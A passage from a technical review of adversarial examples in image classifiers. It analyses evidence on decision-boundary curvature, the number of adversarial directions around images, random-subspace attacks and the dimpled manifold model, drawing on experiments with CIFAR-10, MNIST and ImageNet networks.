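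|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 15 | 0.209 |
| Adversarially trained | 2 | 4 | 3.618 |

The robust network needed half as many steps even though the perturbation was 17 times as long. If adversarial training had only enlarged the standard network's scores and boundary together, the number of steps would have stayed the same. But DeepFool uses the scores, which can become more linear without the boundary changing shape.

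Another of their experiments avoids this problem by using attacks that rely only on the network's labels, which rescaling the scores doesn't change. On the standard network, GeoDA, which Rahmati and others had designed on the assumption that the boundary is nearly flat, did about as well as another attack, HSJA. On the robust network, GeoDA found much smaller perturbations than HSJA did with the same number of queries. Rahmati and colleagues attribute this to the robust network's flatter boundary. This explanation is reasonable, but the two attacks differ in other ways, and the experiment doesn't measure curvature.

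Paiton and colleagues also report a ratio that doesn't depend on scale. Within each adversarial subspace, they divided the largest distance to the boundary in any sampled direction by the largest distance along the directions that define the subspace. The ratio was consistently lower for the robust network, so its boundary has fewer deep recesses relative to its distance from the image. This suggests a more regular boundary but not necessarily a flatter one, because a spherical boundary centred on the image would have a ratio of 1 but curve in every direction.

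I think the evidence is strong that adversarial training lowers the decision boundary's curvature near CIFAR-10 images, but weaker that it flattens the boundary's shape after accounting for the larger margin.

### Do hard training examples bend the boundary?

*The Easy Path to Robustness* (Ramesh, Roy and colleagues, 2025) claims that training on hard examples makes the boundary more curved. It calls an image hard if small changes to the image have a large effect on the loss, averaged over training. Such images tend to be unusual or mislabelled.

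Their evidence about curvature is a drawing of a toy problem with 1,200 points in a plane. A network trained on all the points had a more winding boundary than one trained on the easiest 720. The harder points plausibly explain the difference, but the second network also had fewer points to separate, and the drawing doesn't include a network trained on 720 random points for comparison.

The researchers did make that comparison on CIFAR-10, but there they measured robustness rather than curvature. With standard training, a network trained on the easiest 60% of the images resisted attacks on easy images better than one trained on a random 60%. This fits the idea that bending a boundary around hard examples brings it closer to the easy ones, but it doesn't show that the first network's boundary was less curved.

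This claim fits Sanyal and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained networks tend to misclassify isolated examples. If it is right, robust networks may have flatter boundaries partly because they are less accurate on unusual images.

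## How many adversarial directions surround an image?

An adversarial direction is a direction from an image in which the decision boundary lies within a stated distance. An image that has one usually has infinitely many, because a slightly tilted direction still leads across the boundary. Researchers therefore count only directions that are orthogonal (at right angles to each other). The space these directions span is called an adversarial subspace. A CIFAR-10 image can have at most 3,072 orthogonal adversarial directions. The count depends on the stated distance and the search method, so figures from different papers are hard to compare.

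### Counting with the slope of the loss

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) makes the problem solvable by treating the loss as linear near the image. If g is the gradient of the loss at the image, a perturbation r raises the loss by about g·r. Suppose the network misclassifies the image once its loss has risen by γ. The task is then to find as many orthogonal perturbations as possible that each have length at most ε and raise the loss by at least γ.

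Let u₁, …, u_k be the directions of these perturbations, each scaled to length 1. A perturbation of length ε along uᵢ raises the loss by ε(g·uᵢ), so every g·uᵢ must be at least γ/ε. Bessel's inequality, a relative of Pythagoras' theorem, limits how many directions can meet this condition. It states that the squared components of g along orthogonal directions can't add up to more than the squared length of g:

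(g·u₁)² + … + (g·u_k)² ≤ ‖g‖²

Each of the k terms is at least γ²/ε², so

k ≤ ε²‖g‖² / γ²

This number, rounded down, is the largest possible number of directions, unless it exceeds the number of pixel values. To reach it, Tramèr and colleagues choose k orthogonal directions that all make the same angle with g, as the three edges at a cube's corner do with the cube's diagonal. The component of g along each direction is then 1/√k of g's length.

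In the linear approximation, γ/‖g‖ is the distance to the boundary, so the bound is the square of the ratio of ε to that distance. If ε is five times the distance, the bound is 25 orthogonal directions, and doubling ε raises it to 100. The paper's informal summary wrongly states that the number of directions grows with γ, but its proof gives the formula above.

A real network's loss is not linear, so the researchers ran every perturbed image through the network and counted only the ones it misclassified. They didn't know the right γ in advance, so they tried several values and kept the one that gave the most directions.

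On MNIST, with perturbations of length up to 5, they found an average of 44.28 adversarial directions around each image for a small fully connected network, of which 24.87 also fooled a second, deeper network. The most vulnerable images had over 200. For a convolutional network, they found an average of 15.18 directions, of which 2.24 also fooled another convolutional network. Other methods found far fewer directions. A search restricted to the region around the image where the network is exactly linear found 2.58 for the fully connected network, and a method based on second derivatives found only one.

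Random perturbations of length 5, drawn from the space that the directions span, fooled the fully connected network 99% of the time and the convolutional one 80% of the time. This is good evidence that the errors fill a continuous region rather than a few isolated spots.

However, a length of 5 is large for MNIST. Kienitz and colleagues' measurements imply that the closest two MNIST images of different classes are about 2.4 apart. Since the bound grows with the square of the length, halving the length to 2.5 would cut 44 directions to about 11.

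### Counts for larger networks

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to the l-infinity norm. In the linear approximation, the most damaging change moves every pixel value by ε in the harmful direction, but this gives only one perturbation.

To get four orthogonal perturbations, the researchers randomly divide the pixel values into four equal groups. Each perturbation moves three groups in the harmful direction and one in the opposite direction, with a different group reversed each time. Any two perturbations agree on two groups and disagree on the other two, so they are orthogonal. Each has, on average, half of the full attack's effect (3/4 − 1/4). With 100 perturbations, each moves 55% of the values in the harmful direction and 45% in the opposite direction, which leaves a tenth of the effect. In general, k perturbations can each have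 1/√k of the full effect, the same factor as in the l2 norm.

The researchers applied this method to 500 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, with budgets of 4, 10 and 16 out of 256 and a limit of 100 directions per photograph. For 30% of the photographs, they found more than 50 adversarial directions against Inception v3, a standard network.

At budgets of 10/256 and above, the search on an adversarially trained version of Inception v3 found no adversarial directions for about 80% of the photographs and 90 or more for most of the rest.

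Many of the zeros are probably search failures. This version was trained only on one-step attacks. A network can resist such attacks without moving its boundary, by bending the loss surface near the image so that the slope there doesn't lead toward an adversarial example. This is called gradient masking, and it can also cause a counting method that relies on the slope to miss adversarial directions.

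Adding a random step to the attack exposed the masking. The one-step attack at 16/256 gave the adversarially trained network an error rate of 26.6%. When the researchers used half of the allowed perturbation for a random step and the rest for a gradient step from there, the error rate rose to 64.8%. The same change raised the standard network's error rate only from 69.6% to 80.0%.

To reduce masking, the researchers also trained networks on perturbations designed for other, fixed networks, because the network in training can't weaken those perturbations. After this ensemble training, only a small fraction of photographs had many adversarial directions. But attacks that take several steps, or begin with a random step, still fooled the new network about as often as they had fooled the earlier version. So the low count is weak evidence that the boundary had moved away from the photographs.

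### Attacks confined to a random subspace

Another approach is to restrict the attacker to a few directions and see whether attacks still work. If they do even when the directions are chosen at random, adversarial perturbations must be plentiful.

The calculation is simple for a flat boundary. The shortest route to the boundary runs along its unit normal, but the attacker can only use the part of the normal that lies inside the permitted subspace. If that part has length s, the attacker has to travel 1/s times the margin. The squared components of the normal add up to 1 over all d dimensions, and a random subspace with m dimensions gets a share of m/d on average. So s is about √(m/d), and the distance to the boundary within the subspace is about

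margin × √(d/m)

Along a single random direction on CIFAR-10, the distance to the decision boundary is about 55 times the margin, which explains why random noise rarely changes a label. Within a random subspace of 31 dimensions, or 1% of the total, the distance is only ten times the margin.

Fawzi and colleagues proved in 2016 that this law extends to gently curved boundaries. They tested it on four standard networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. Even when the attacker could use only 1% of the dimensions, the average distance was just 4% to 10% more than the law predicts. Individual images varied more, especially on MNIST, where the standard deviation was 34% of the predicted distance.

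The researchers also tried a non-random subspace, allowing only perturbations that combined the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various sizes and positions. This gave the attacker about one dimension in every 228. The resulting perturbation changed the classifier's label for a photograph and was practically invisible.

We can turn the law around to find how many random dimensions an attacker needs for a given budget:

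m = d × (margin/ε)²

The standard CIFAR-10 network that Paiton and colleagues measured has a median margin of about 0.11. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker would need a random subspace of about 150 dimensions, or 5% of the total of 3,072. For the same margin and budget, the gradient-aligned bound gives about 20 orthogonal directions. The two numbers multiply to roughly 3,072 because, for a flat boundary in d dimensions, having k orthogonal adversarial directions is equivalent to being vulnerable in a typical random subspace with d/k dimensions.

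Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured how often PGD attacks succeed when restricted to random subspaces. They tested standard networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The success rate fell substantially only when the subspace had less than about 10% of the input dimensions.

They also found a trade-off between dimensions and budget. In the l2 norm, the success rate depends almost entirely on ε√(m/d), as Fawzi and colleagues' law suggests. In the l-infinity norm, it depends on ε(m/d). An attacker who can change only a tenth of the pixel values therefore needs about 3.2 times the budget in l2, but ten times in l-infinity.

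A linear classifier explains the difference. In the l-infinity norm, an attacker who can change only a tenth of the pixel values gets about a tenth of the effect of changing them all. In the l2 norm, the attacker can use the leftover budget to change those values more, which recovers part of the lost effect.

This trade-off also means the 10% threshold depends on the attack budget, not just the network. In the l-infinity norm, doubling the budget halves the number of dimensions needed for the same success rate. The threshold reflects the budgets Godfrey and colleagues tested, many of which were far larger than an unrestricted attacker would need. They also counted an image as a successful attack if the network misclassified it before any attack. The ImageNet network's accuracy was about 73%, so its success curve starts at about 27%.

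### Subspaces chosen to help the attacker

Random subspaces are a poor choice for an attacker who knows something about the network. In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) prove lower bounds on the success rate of attacks confined to any given subspace, for two-class classifiers whose scores are smooth enough. The bounds depend on the margins and on how much of the slope of the scores lies inside the subspace. A random subspace captures only the share of the slope expected from its dimension, but if the slopes at different images point in similar directions, a small subspace can capture much of the slope at most images.

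Standard networks appear to have such subspaces. Adversarial perturbations for CIFAR-10 keep much of their length when projected onto the 200 curved directions that Fawzi and colleagues collected in 2017. If the boundary were flat, an attacker restricted to these directions would need a perturbation about 1.6 times the margin, compared with about 4 times for 200 random directions.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports the reverse experiment, removing directions from an attack. The method computes a subspace from a trained network's weights, without following the slope of the loss. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay in this subspace reduced the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension reduced it only to 25.42%. The attack therefore depended mostly on the computed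 subspace, but it kept about a third of its original success rate without it.

None of these subspace experiments compares robust and standard networks, so they can't tell us how adversarial training changes the count.

### Searching one direction at a time

Paiton and colleagues do make that comparison. They first look for the boundary point closest to an image, then for the closest one in any direction orthogonal to the first direction, then in any direction orthogonal to the first two, and so on. They keep every pixel value between 0 and 1 during the search.

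This method is greedy because it makes each perturbation as short as possible, regardless of later ones. The gradient-aligned method instead divides the slope equally among all directions. No practical search can guarantee finding the closest boundary point, so the distances Paiton and colleagues report are upper bounds.

They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that both a standard and a robust ResNet-50 classified correctly. The search found 50 directions for every image, which is a minimum because they stopped it there to save computation. On MNIST, where they used 500 images, the search usually found fewer than 30.

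The two CIFAR-10 networks differ in how far the boundary is from the image, and the number of directions alone doesn't distinguish them. The table gives each network's accuracy when the attacker can move a stated l2 distance along only the first, second, fifth or tenth direction.

| Length | Network | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Standard | 51.4% | 62.9% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
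| 0.1 | Robust | 86.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | Standard | 1.9% | 4.8% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| 0.25 | Robust | 79.9% | 89.0% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | Standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | Robust | 65.4% | 84.5% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| 1 | Standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | Robust | 36.3% | 54.5% | 65.4% | 73.6% |
| 2 | Standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | Robust | 2.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 17.3% |

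At a length of 0.5, the standard network's accuracy is 0% in each of the first ten directions. The robust network's accuracy rises from 65.4% in the first direction to 87.2% in the fourth and stays there through the tenth.

These percentages match each network's accuracy on the whole test set, 95.25% or 90.83%, multiplied by the share of the 100 images that keep their label, so we can convert them into numbers of images. At a length of 0.5, all 100 images have at least ten adversarial directions in the standard network. In the robust network, 28 images have at least one, seven have at least two, and four have ten. The search therefore found only one direction for 21 of those 28 images.

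Adversarial training therefore greatly reduces the number of adversarial directions at a fixed distance, but much of the reduction occurs because the whole boundary moves farther from the image. Interpolating between the rows of the table gives a median distance that rises from about 0.11 in the first direction to 0.17 in the tenth for the standard network, and from about 0.84 to 1.5 for the robust one. Relative to the margin, the two networks are similar, since the tenth direction is 1.6 times as far as the first in the standard network and 1.8 times as far in the robust one.

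The distance to the boundary increases much faster from one direction to the next on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, at a length of 2, the standard network's accuracy is 1.8% in the first direction and 93.6% in the tenth. On CIFAR-10, at a length of 0.25, the standard network's accuracy is also close to 1.8% in the first direction, but only 10.5% in the tenth.

To check the space between the directions, Paiton and colleagues sampled 100 random directions within each adversarial subspace and searched along them for the boundary. As they added dimensions to the subspace, the average distance to the boundary rose smoothly, with most of the increase in the first few dimensions. The boundary therefore usually stays close between the directions that the search found, although in some images it is much further away. Similarly, Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST that random perturbations from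 an adversarial subspace usually fool the network.

Not every adversarial direction counted for the robust network leads to a clear mistake, because some of the perturbed images have begun to look like the class it predicts. In one example, a perturbation of length 1.12 adds wheel-like shapes to a ship, and at a glance a person could mistake the result for a car. But in another, a horse is still clearly a horse after a perturbation of length 1.2. The robust network's perturbations become noticeable to a person at around the twentieth direction, while the standard network's become noticeable only after the fiftieth.

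### The problem with clipping

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier counts on MNIST are unreliable because the directions weren't orthogonal. A perturbation can push some pixel values below 0 or above 1. Many researchers clip these values to the nearest limit before giving the image to the network, which changes the direction of the perturbation.

For example, take an image with two pixels, the first at 0 and the second at 0.5. The perturbations (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, 0.3) are at right angles. The second perturbation would make the first pixel negative, so clipping changes that perturbation to (0, 0.3). This reduces the angle between the two perturbations to 45 degrees.

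The problem is serious on MNIST, where over 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or 1. Paiton and colleagues repeated Tramèr and colleagues' method on 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of perturbations was orthogonal after clipping. They found the same problem in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, where He, Li and Song (2018) measured distances to the boundary in many random directions. On MNIST, they used 784 orthogonal directions, as many as an image has pixels, but clipping made the directions bunch together.

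This objection undermines the exact figure of 44 directions, since Bessel's inequality only applies to orthogonal directions, but it doesn't show that the true number is small. Perturbations can span 44 dimensions without being orthogonal, and Paiton and colleagues don't report how many dimensions remain after clipping. Their own search also found many directions on CIFAR-10 without clipping.

Tramèr and colleagues also clipped the ImageNet images, but the distortion is probably smaller there, because photographs usually have fewer pixels at the limits and the budget was at most 16/256. Godfrey and colleagues' experiments with random sets of pixels avoid the problem, because clipping the pixels that the attacker can change leaves the perturbation in the same subspace.

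When Paiton and colleagues sampled random directions within the subspaces, they discarded boundary points outside the allowed pixel range. Longer perturbations are more likely to leave this range, so the reported averages probably make the boundary look closer than it is. For the standard MNIST network, about 90% of the boundary points in six-dimensional subspaces were out of range. On CIFAR-10, they kept at least 40% of the sampled directions for the standard network and at least 60% for the robust one. The bias may differ between these two networks because they discarded more points for the standard one. The table above avoids this problem because it uses only the directions from the search itself.

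The networks are also fairly old, with the ResNet-50s coming from a 2019 software library and the larger WideResNet-70s from a 2020 paper. The boundary was farther away for the robust WideResNet-70 than for the robust ResNet-50, but this difference was much smaller than the one between robust and standard networks. As with curvature, the researchers compared training runs only on MNIST, where distances varied less between five runs than between images. The same may not hold for CIFAR-10.

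## Does a large adversarial subspace imply a complicated boundary?

A perfectly flat boundary can produce a high count of adversarial directions, depending on how researchers count them. A linear classifier shows why.

### Counting directions around a flat boundary

Imagine a two-dimensional image space in which the boundary is a vertical line 0.1 to the right of an image. Tramèr and colleagues' gradient-aligned method would choose two orthogonal diagonals, one pointing up and right and the other down and right, which both reach the line at a distance of 0.14. The greedy method of Paiton and colleagues would start with the shortest route, straight to the right. The only directions orthogonal to that are up and down, which never reach the line. So the first method finds two adversarial directions for this image, and the second finds one.

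For a flat boundary in many dimensions, the gradient-aligned count is the squared ratio of budget to margin, rounded down. With a budget of 0.5, the count is 25 at a margin of 0.1 and zero at a margin of 0.6. The boundary is flat in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the margin.

The greedy count for a two-class linear classifier is always one, because a change orthogonal to the weights doesn't affect the score difference. With ten classes, an attacker could reverse any of nine score differences. Each greedy direction uses up at least one of them, so the count is at most nine.

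The same limit applies to some curved boundaries. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If a wrong class occupies a convex region, the whole region lies beyond a flat sheet that passes through the region's closest point to the image and is orthogonal to the shortest route there. No direction orthogonal to that route can reach the region, so a convex region supplies only one greedy direction, even if it bulges towards the image in a sharp spike. To supply more, the wrong class has to wrap partly around the image or occupy several separate regions.

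A flat boundary could explain the counts of gradient-aligned directions. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 directions at a length of 5, as expected for a flat boundary 0.75 from the image. On ImageNet, a flat boundary 2.3/256 away in the l-infinity norm would give about 50 directions at a budget of 16/256. But Paiton and colleagues found 50 greedy directions for every CIFAR-10 image, and flat boundaries between ten classes would allow at most nine, so those boundaries must be curved.

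We can't tell how much a boundary bends from the number of adversarial directions alone. Suppose the boundary is part of a sphere of radius R that curves around the image, and the shortest path from the image to the boundary has length m (the margin). In any direction at right angles to that path, the distance to the boundary is √(2Rm − m²). With a margin of 0.11 and a radius of 100, this is about 4.7. An almost flat boundary can therefore have an adversarial direction in every dimension if we allow perturbations that long.

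The distances are more informative. In Paiton and colleagues' data, the boundary is about 1.6 times as far away along the tenth direction as along the first for the standard network, and 1.8 times for the robust one. In the spherical model, these ratios imply that curvature times margin is about 0.6 and 0.5, respectively. The robust network's curvature would be about one-ninth of the standard network's, but its margin is 7.6 times larger, so its boundary would be only slightly flatter relative to the margin.

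This model is crude, and other shapes can give similar distances. An image at the centre of a cube has an adversarial direction in every dimension, with the boundary equally far away along each one. The boundary is flat at each of the closest points and bends only at the cube's edges.

### What changes after adversarial training

The gradient-aligned count may fall simply because the margin is larger. With a flat boundary and a budget of 0.5, increasing the margin from the standard network's median of 0.11 to the robust network's 0.84 would reduce the count from about 20 to zero.

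Paiton and colleagues' distance coefficient is a better guide to shape. It is the ratio of the boundary's distance from the image in directions between a subspace's axes to its largest distance along those axes. For a 50-dimensional cube centred on the image, the coefficient can reach about 7 at the corners.

A larger margin alone can't explain the robust network's smaller coefficients. The researchers discarded out-of-range points, which tend to be distant, mostly for the standard network, so the true difference in coefficients is probably larger. The robust boundary seems to surround the image more evenly, but its smaller coefficient isn't evidence that it is flat. A perfectly flat boundary would have a very large coefficient, because some directions run almost parallel to it.

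The regions around the image also belong to a wider variety of classes. For each original class, Paiton and colleagues calculated the entropy of the wrong labels in the first 50 directions. Entropy is higher when the labels are more evenly spread.

| Original class | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, robust | WideResNet-70, standard | WideResNet-70, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
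| Car | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Dog | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Frog | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| Horse | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Truck | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.79 |

Entropy for cats rose from 1.56 to 1.97, which, assuming natural logarithms, is like going from 4.8 equally common wrong labels to 7.2. For ships it fell, from the equivalent of 5.7 labels to 4.0. Entropy rose for eight of the ten classes in ResNet-50 but only six in the larger WideResNet-70, where the average rise was also less than half as large. For cats, it rose in one design and fell in the other. The figures for individual classes aren't reliable, because they come from only ten images per class and one network of each kind.

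These entropies describe the first 50 directions, which extend much further from the image in the robust network. Adversarial training reduces the number of wrong classes within a fixed distance of the image. In the robust ResNet-50, the search found no wrong class within an l2 distance of 0.5 for 72 of the 100 images.

The boundary can be less curved when the adversarial directions lead to more classes. If all 50 directions lead to one wrong class, that class's region has to wrap around the image or come in several parts. If they lead to nine classes, nine of the directions could each reach a flat piece of the boundary, one for each class. The boundary would then have more pieces, but each could be flatter.

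### Directions that leave the set of natural images

One explanation for the many adversarial directions is that photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) assumes that the images of each class lie on a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than image space. The difference in dimensions is called the codimension. If CIFAR-10 images formed a manifold of 128 dimensions, its codimension would be 2,944, so an attacker could leave it in that many orthogonal directions.

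A robust classifier has to be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold, but the training images lie only on the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that adversarial training may cover only a small fraction of the tube. Suppose the manifold is a flat two-dimensional sheet in d-dimensional space, and the training images form a grid just dense enough for balls of radius ε around them to cover the sheet. Their formula implies that the balls fill at most π/d of the tube, which is 31% in ten dimensions and 0.1% in 3,072.

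This argument doesn't require a complicated boundary. Suppose two classes sit at −1 and +1 along one coordinate, and the other 3,071 coordinates are always zero in the data. A linear classifier with a weight of 1 on the useful coordinate and 0.1 on each of the others classifies every image correctly, but the extra weights tilt its boundary and reduce the margin from 1 to 1/√(1 + 3,071 × 0.01), or about 0.18. With a perturbation budget of 0.5, the gradient-aligned method finds seven orthogonal adversarial directions. Setting the extra weights to zero would make the classifier both simpler and more robust.

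Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the effect of codimension with two concentric circles, of radius 1 and 3, in spaces of increasing dimension. Standard networks became steadily less robust on average as the codimension rose. Tilting probably explains much of this decline. When an input coordinate is always zero, ordinary training never changes the first-layer weights attached to it, so they keep their random starting values, which an attacker can exploit.

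The circles also show how robustness can require a boundary with more pieces. A triangle can separate them, but a polygon needs four sides to stay at least 0.5 from both circles and eight to stay at least 0.9 away. The octagon has more sides than the triangle but much gentler corners, so it is more complicated by one measure and smoother by another. For spheres in ten dimensions, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's method implies that staying 0.9 away takes thousands of flat pieces.

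### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes a more specific picture of the boundary. It treats the natural images as a horizontal sheet halfway up a box, with clusters of red and blue points on the sheet. When Shamir and colleagues trained a small network on such data, the boundary lay close to the whole sheet, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones, rather than forming a vertical wall between them, as one might expect.

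In the dimpled manifold model, training has two phases. In the clinging phase, the decision boundary quickly moves close to the image manifold. In the slower dimpling phase, it develops shallow bulges that put each training image on the correct side. Shallow bulges are enough because the classifier's scores change steeply in the direction perpendicular to the manifold. For the same reason, a short move in that direction takes an image across the boundary without making it look like the other class.

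For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few rounds of training and then fluctuated. This fits the two phases, but the distance would also fall if a flat boundary moved closer to the images.

Shamir and colleagues then approximated the manifold for real images with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct it. They compared each adversarial perturbation with its component along the manifold, and ran separate attacks along the manifold and perpendicular to it.

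| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold dimensions / image dimensions | 16 / 784 | 128 / 3,072 | 3,584 / 150,528 |
| Whole length ÷ length along manifold, random direction | 7.00 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Whole length ÷ length along manifold, adversarial perturbation | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.50 |
| Adversarial distance, unrestricted | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
| Adversarial distance, along manifold | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |
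| Adversarial distance, at right angles to manifold | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |

The perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the manifold, but so are random directions, because the manifold has so few dimensions. Adversarial perturbations were more perpendicular than random ones only on CIFAR-10, and were less perpendicular on MNIST and ImageNet. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST differs because a linear classifier can do well on it.

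The distances aren't evidence of dimples either. If the boundary were flat, the distance along the manifold would be the unrestricted distance multiplied by the ratio for adversarial perturbations. This gives 3.72, 1.68 and 0.82, close to the measured 3.68, 1.87 and 0.849. The results don't refute the model, since shallow dimples might look flat over such short distances, but a flat boundary would also roughly explain them.

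The approximation of the manifold is also poor. The average CIFAR-10 reconstruction was 7.88 away from its image, 26 times the adversarial distance. Shamir and colleagues calculated the manifold's directions at the reconstruction and applied them at the original image, where the true directions could differ.

Shamir and colleagues also use the model to explain a surprising result from Ilyas and colleagues. A network trained only on adversarial images, with the wrong labels that the attacks produced, can still classify ordinary test images fairly well. According to the model, the new network recreates nearly the same dimpled boundary that the attacks crossed. But the original network gives the adversarial images those labels whatever the shape of its boundary, so a flat boundary would explain the result as well.

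Shamir and colleagues argue that adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples, so the boundary of a robust network should make sharper turns. If the dimples form a wave with fixed spacing, making them 7.6 times as deep makes the crests bend 7.6 times as sharply. Paiton and colleagues instead found lower curvature in robust networks, both near adversarial examples and between test images. This is reasonably strong evidence against the prediction, although a fairer test would measure curvature only in the directions in which natural images vary.

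Another prediction has held up better. As the dimples deepen, the shortest path across the boundary should run more along the manifold, so perturbations should look more like the wrong class. Some of Paiton and colleagues' perturbed images fit this prediction. For example, the perturbation for the robust network added wheel-like shapes to a ship.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Salvatore and colleagues object that leaving the manifold can't fully explain adversarial examples, because Stutz and colleagues (2019) found some that lie on it. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports experiments in which attacks that approximately stayed on the manifold succeeded more often than attacks that left it. This result is hard to reconcile with Shamir and colleagues' distances, but both results depend on how the researchers approximated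 the manifold.

Stutz and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by generating artificial images from a known manifold. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) recounts that most of the adversarial examples lay off this manifold. Robustness on the manifold seemed to be associated with ordinary accuracy on new images. The off-manifold account may therefore explain most adversarial examples, and the rest may be ordinary mistakes.

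Ordinary mistakes can also be close to most images. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied a simple artificial dataset of points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, so the codimension was only one. It proved an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest mistake that depends on the error rate but not on the model.

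We can see why on a single sphere of radius 1. If a classifier mislabels 0.1% of the points, the average distance to a mistake is at most about 0.14, even though two random points are typically 1.41 apart. The mistakes are furthest away on average when they form a cap cut off by a flat boundary, so having mistakes this close doesn't require a complicated boundary either.

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) lists the dimpled manifold model among several competing explanations for adversarial examples and describes their cause as an open problem.

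### Directions that serve both accuracy and attack

The vulnerable directions may also be the ones that a network needs to classify images. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) looked for directions in which the scores of standard networks curve strongly across many images. When they kept only the parts of images along a fairly small number of these directions, the networks often retained most of their accuracy. Adversarial perturbations were concentrated in the same directions. Moving images in the flattest directions had almost no effect on the scores.

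Removing vulnerable directions should therefore reduce accuracy. Jetley and colleagues tested this by shrinking ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels across and enlarging them again before classification. The network's accuracy fell from 58% to 48%, while the success rate of existing perturbations fell from 100% to 42%. Scaling the perturbations up tenfold raised their success rate to 88%, and they were still tiny compared with the images.

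This overlap alone doesn't imply a curved boundary. A two-class linear classifier has a flat boundary, yet the direction of its weights is both the only useful one and the only one a greedy attacker can exploit. Jetley and colleagues also measured the curvature of the scores in directions not restricted to the boundary, so a high value can mean that the scores steepen and not that the boundary bends. Directions from ordinary DeepFool perturbations gave much the same results.

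Jetley and colleagues' clearest evidence that the boundary bends is that adding a pattern to an image and subtracting it often had roughly the same effect on a network's output. For example, a CIFAR-10 network labelled a photograph of a deer as a frog whether a faint striped pattern was added or subtracted. In a two-class linear classifier, if adding a pattern moves an image towards the boundary, subtracting it moves the image away. They suggest that networks learn to ignore whether a pattern is added or subtracted because natural objects can be lighter or darker than their background.

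They conclude that real robustness will require "a fundamentally more insightful (and likely complicated) use of features". This is a conjecture about robust networks based on experiments with standard ones. Those experiments remove directions from the input, whereas adversarial training can keep a direction and change how the network responds to it.

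## Do the classes of a robust network fill fewer dimensions of image space?

Salvatore and colleagues study everything a network assigns to a class, including inputs that look like static, whereas counts of adversarial directions describe the boundary around one image at a time. They take all the points in the image cube that a network labels as, say, a cat with more than 90% probability. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for cats, though "confident region" is a plainer name. They argue that the confident regions of standard networks spread over far more dimensions than photographs do, and that this is why adversarial examples exist.

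To sample a region, they start with random pixel values between 0 and 1 and repeatedly adjust them to raise the probability of the class, clipping the values to the allowed range after each step. They stop as soon as the probability passes 90%. They estimate the dimension from up to a million such samples.

### Two estimates of dimension

The participation ratio starts from the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions, a set of orthogonal directions that capture how the samples vary. It is

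(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Three equal variances give a ratio of 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, because one direction has most of the variance. If one direction has a variance of 100 and a thousand others have 0.1 each, the ratio is only about 4, even though the samples vary in 1,001 directions.

The ratio is therefore a weighted count of the directions of variation, in which directions with little variation count for little. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) notes that the ratio can't exceed the number of directions with any variation, and shows that small samples bias it heavily.

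The two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses distances instead. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest sample by the distance to the nearest. If the samples spread evenly over a surface of d dimensions, the chance that this ratio exceeds μ is μ⁻ᵈ. For example, the ratio is above 2 for a quarter of the samples in two dimensions and about one in a million in 20 dimensions. The estimate is the d that best fits the observed ratios.

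This works only if the samples are dense enough for the surface to look even around each one, and the number required grows exponentially with the dimension. A grid with two positions per dimension has over a million points in 20 dimensions. With too few samples, the estimate is too low, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their large values as lower bounds. Their estimates were still rising at a million samples.

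Noise causes the opposite error. When Chun and colleagues added noise to artificial data of known dimension, the two-nearest-neighbour estimate came out much too high. The estimate is therefore not a lower bound on the dimension of the surface underlying noisy data.

### Results on CIFAR-10

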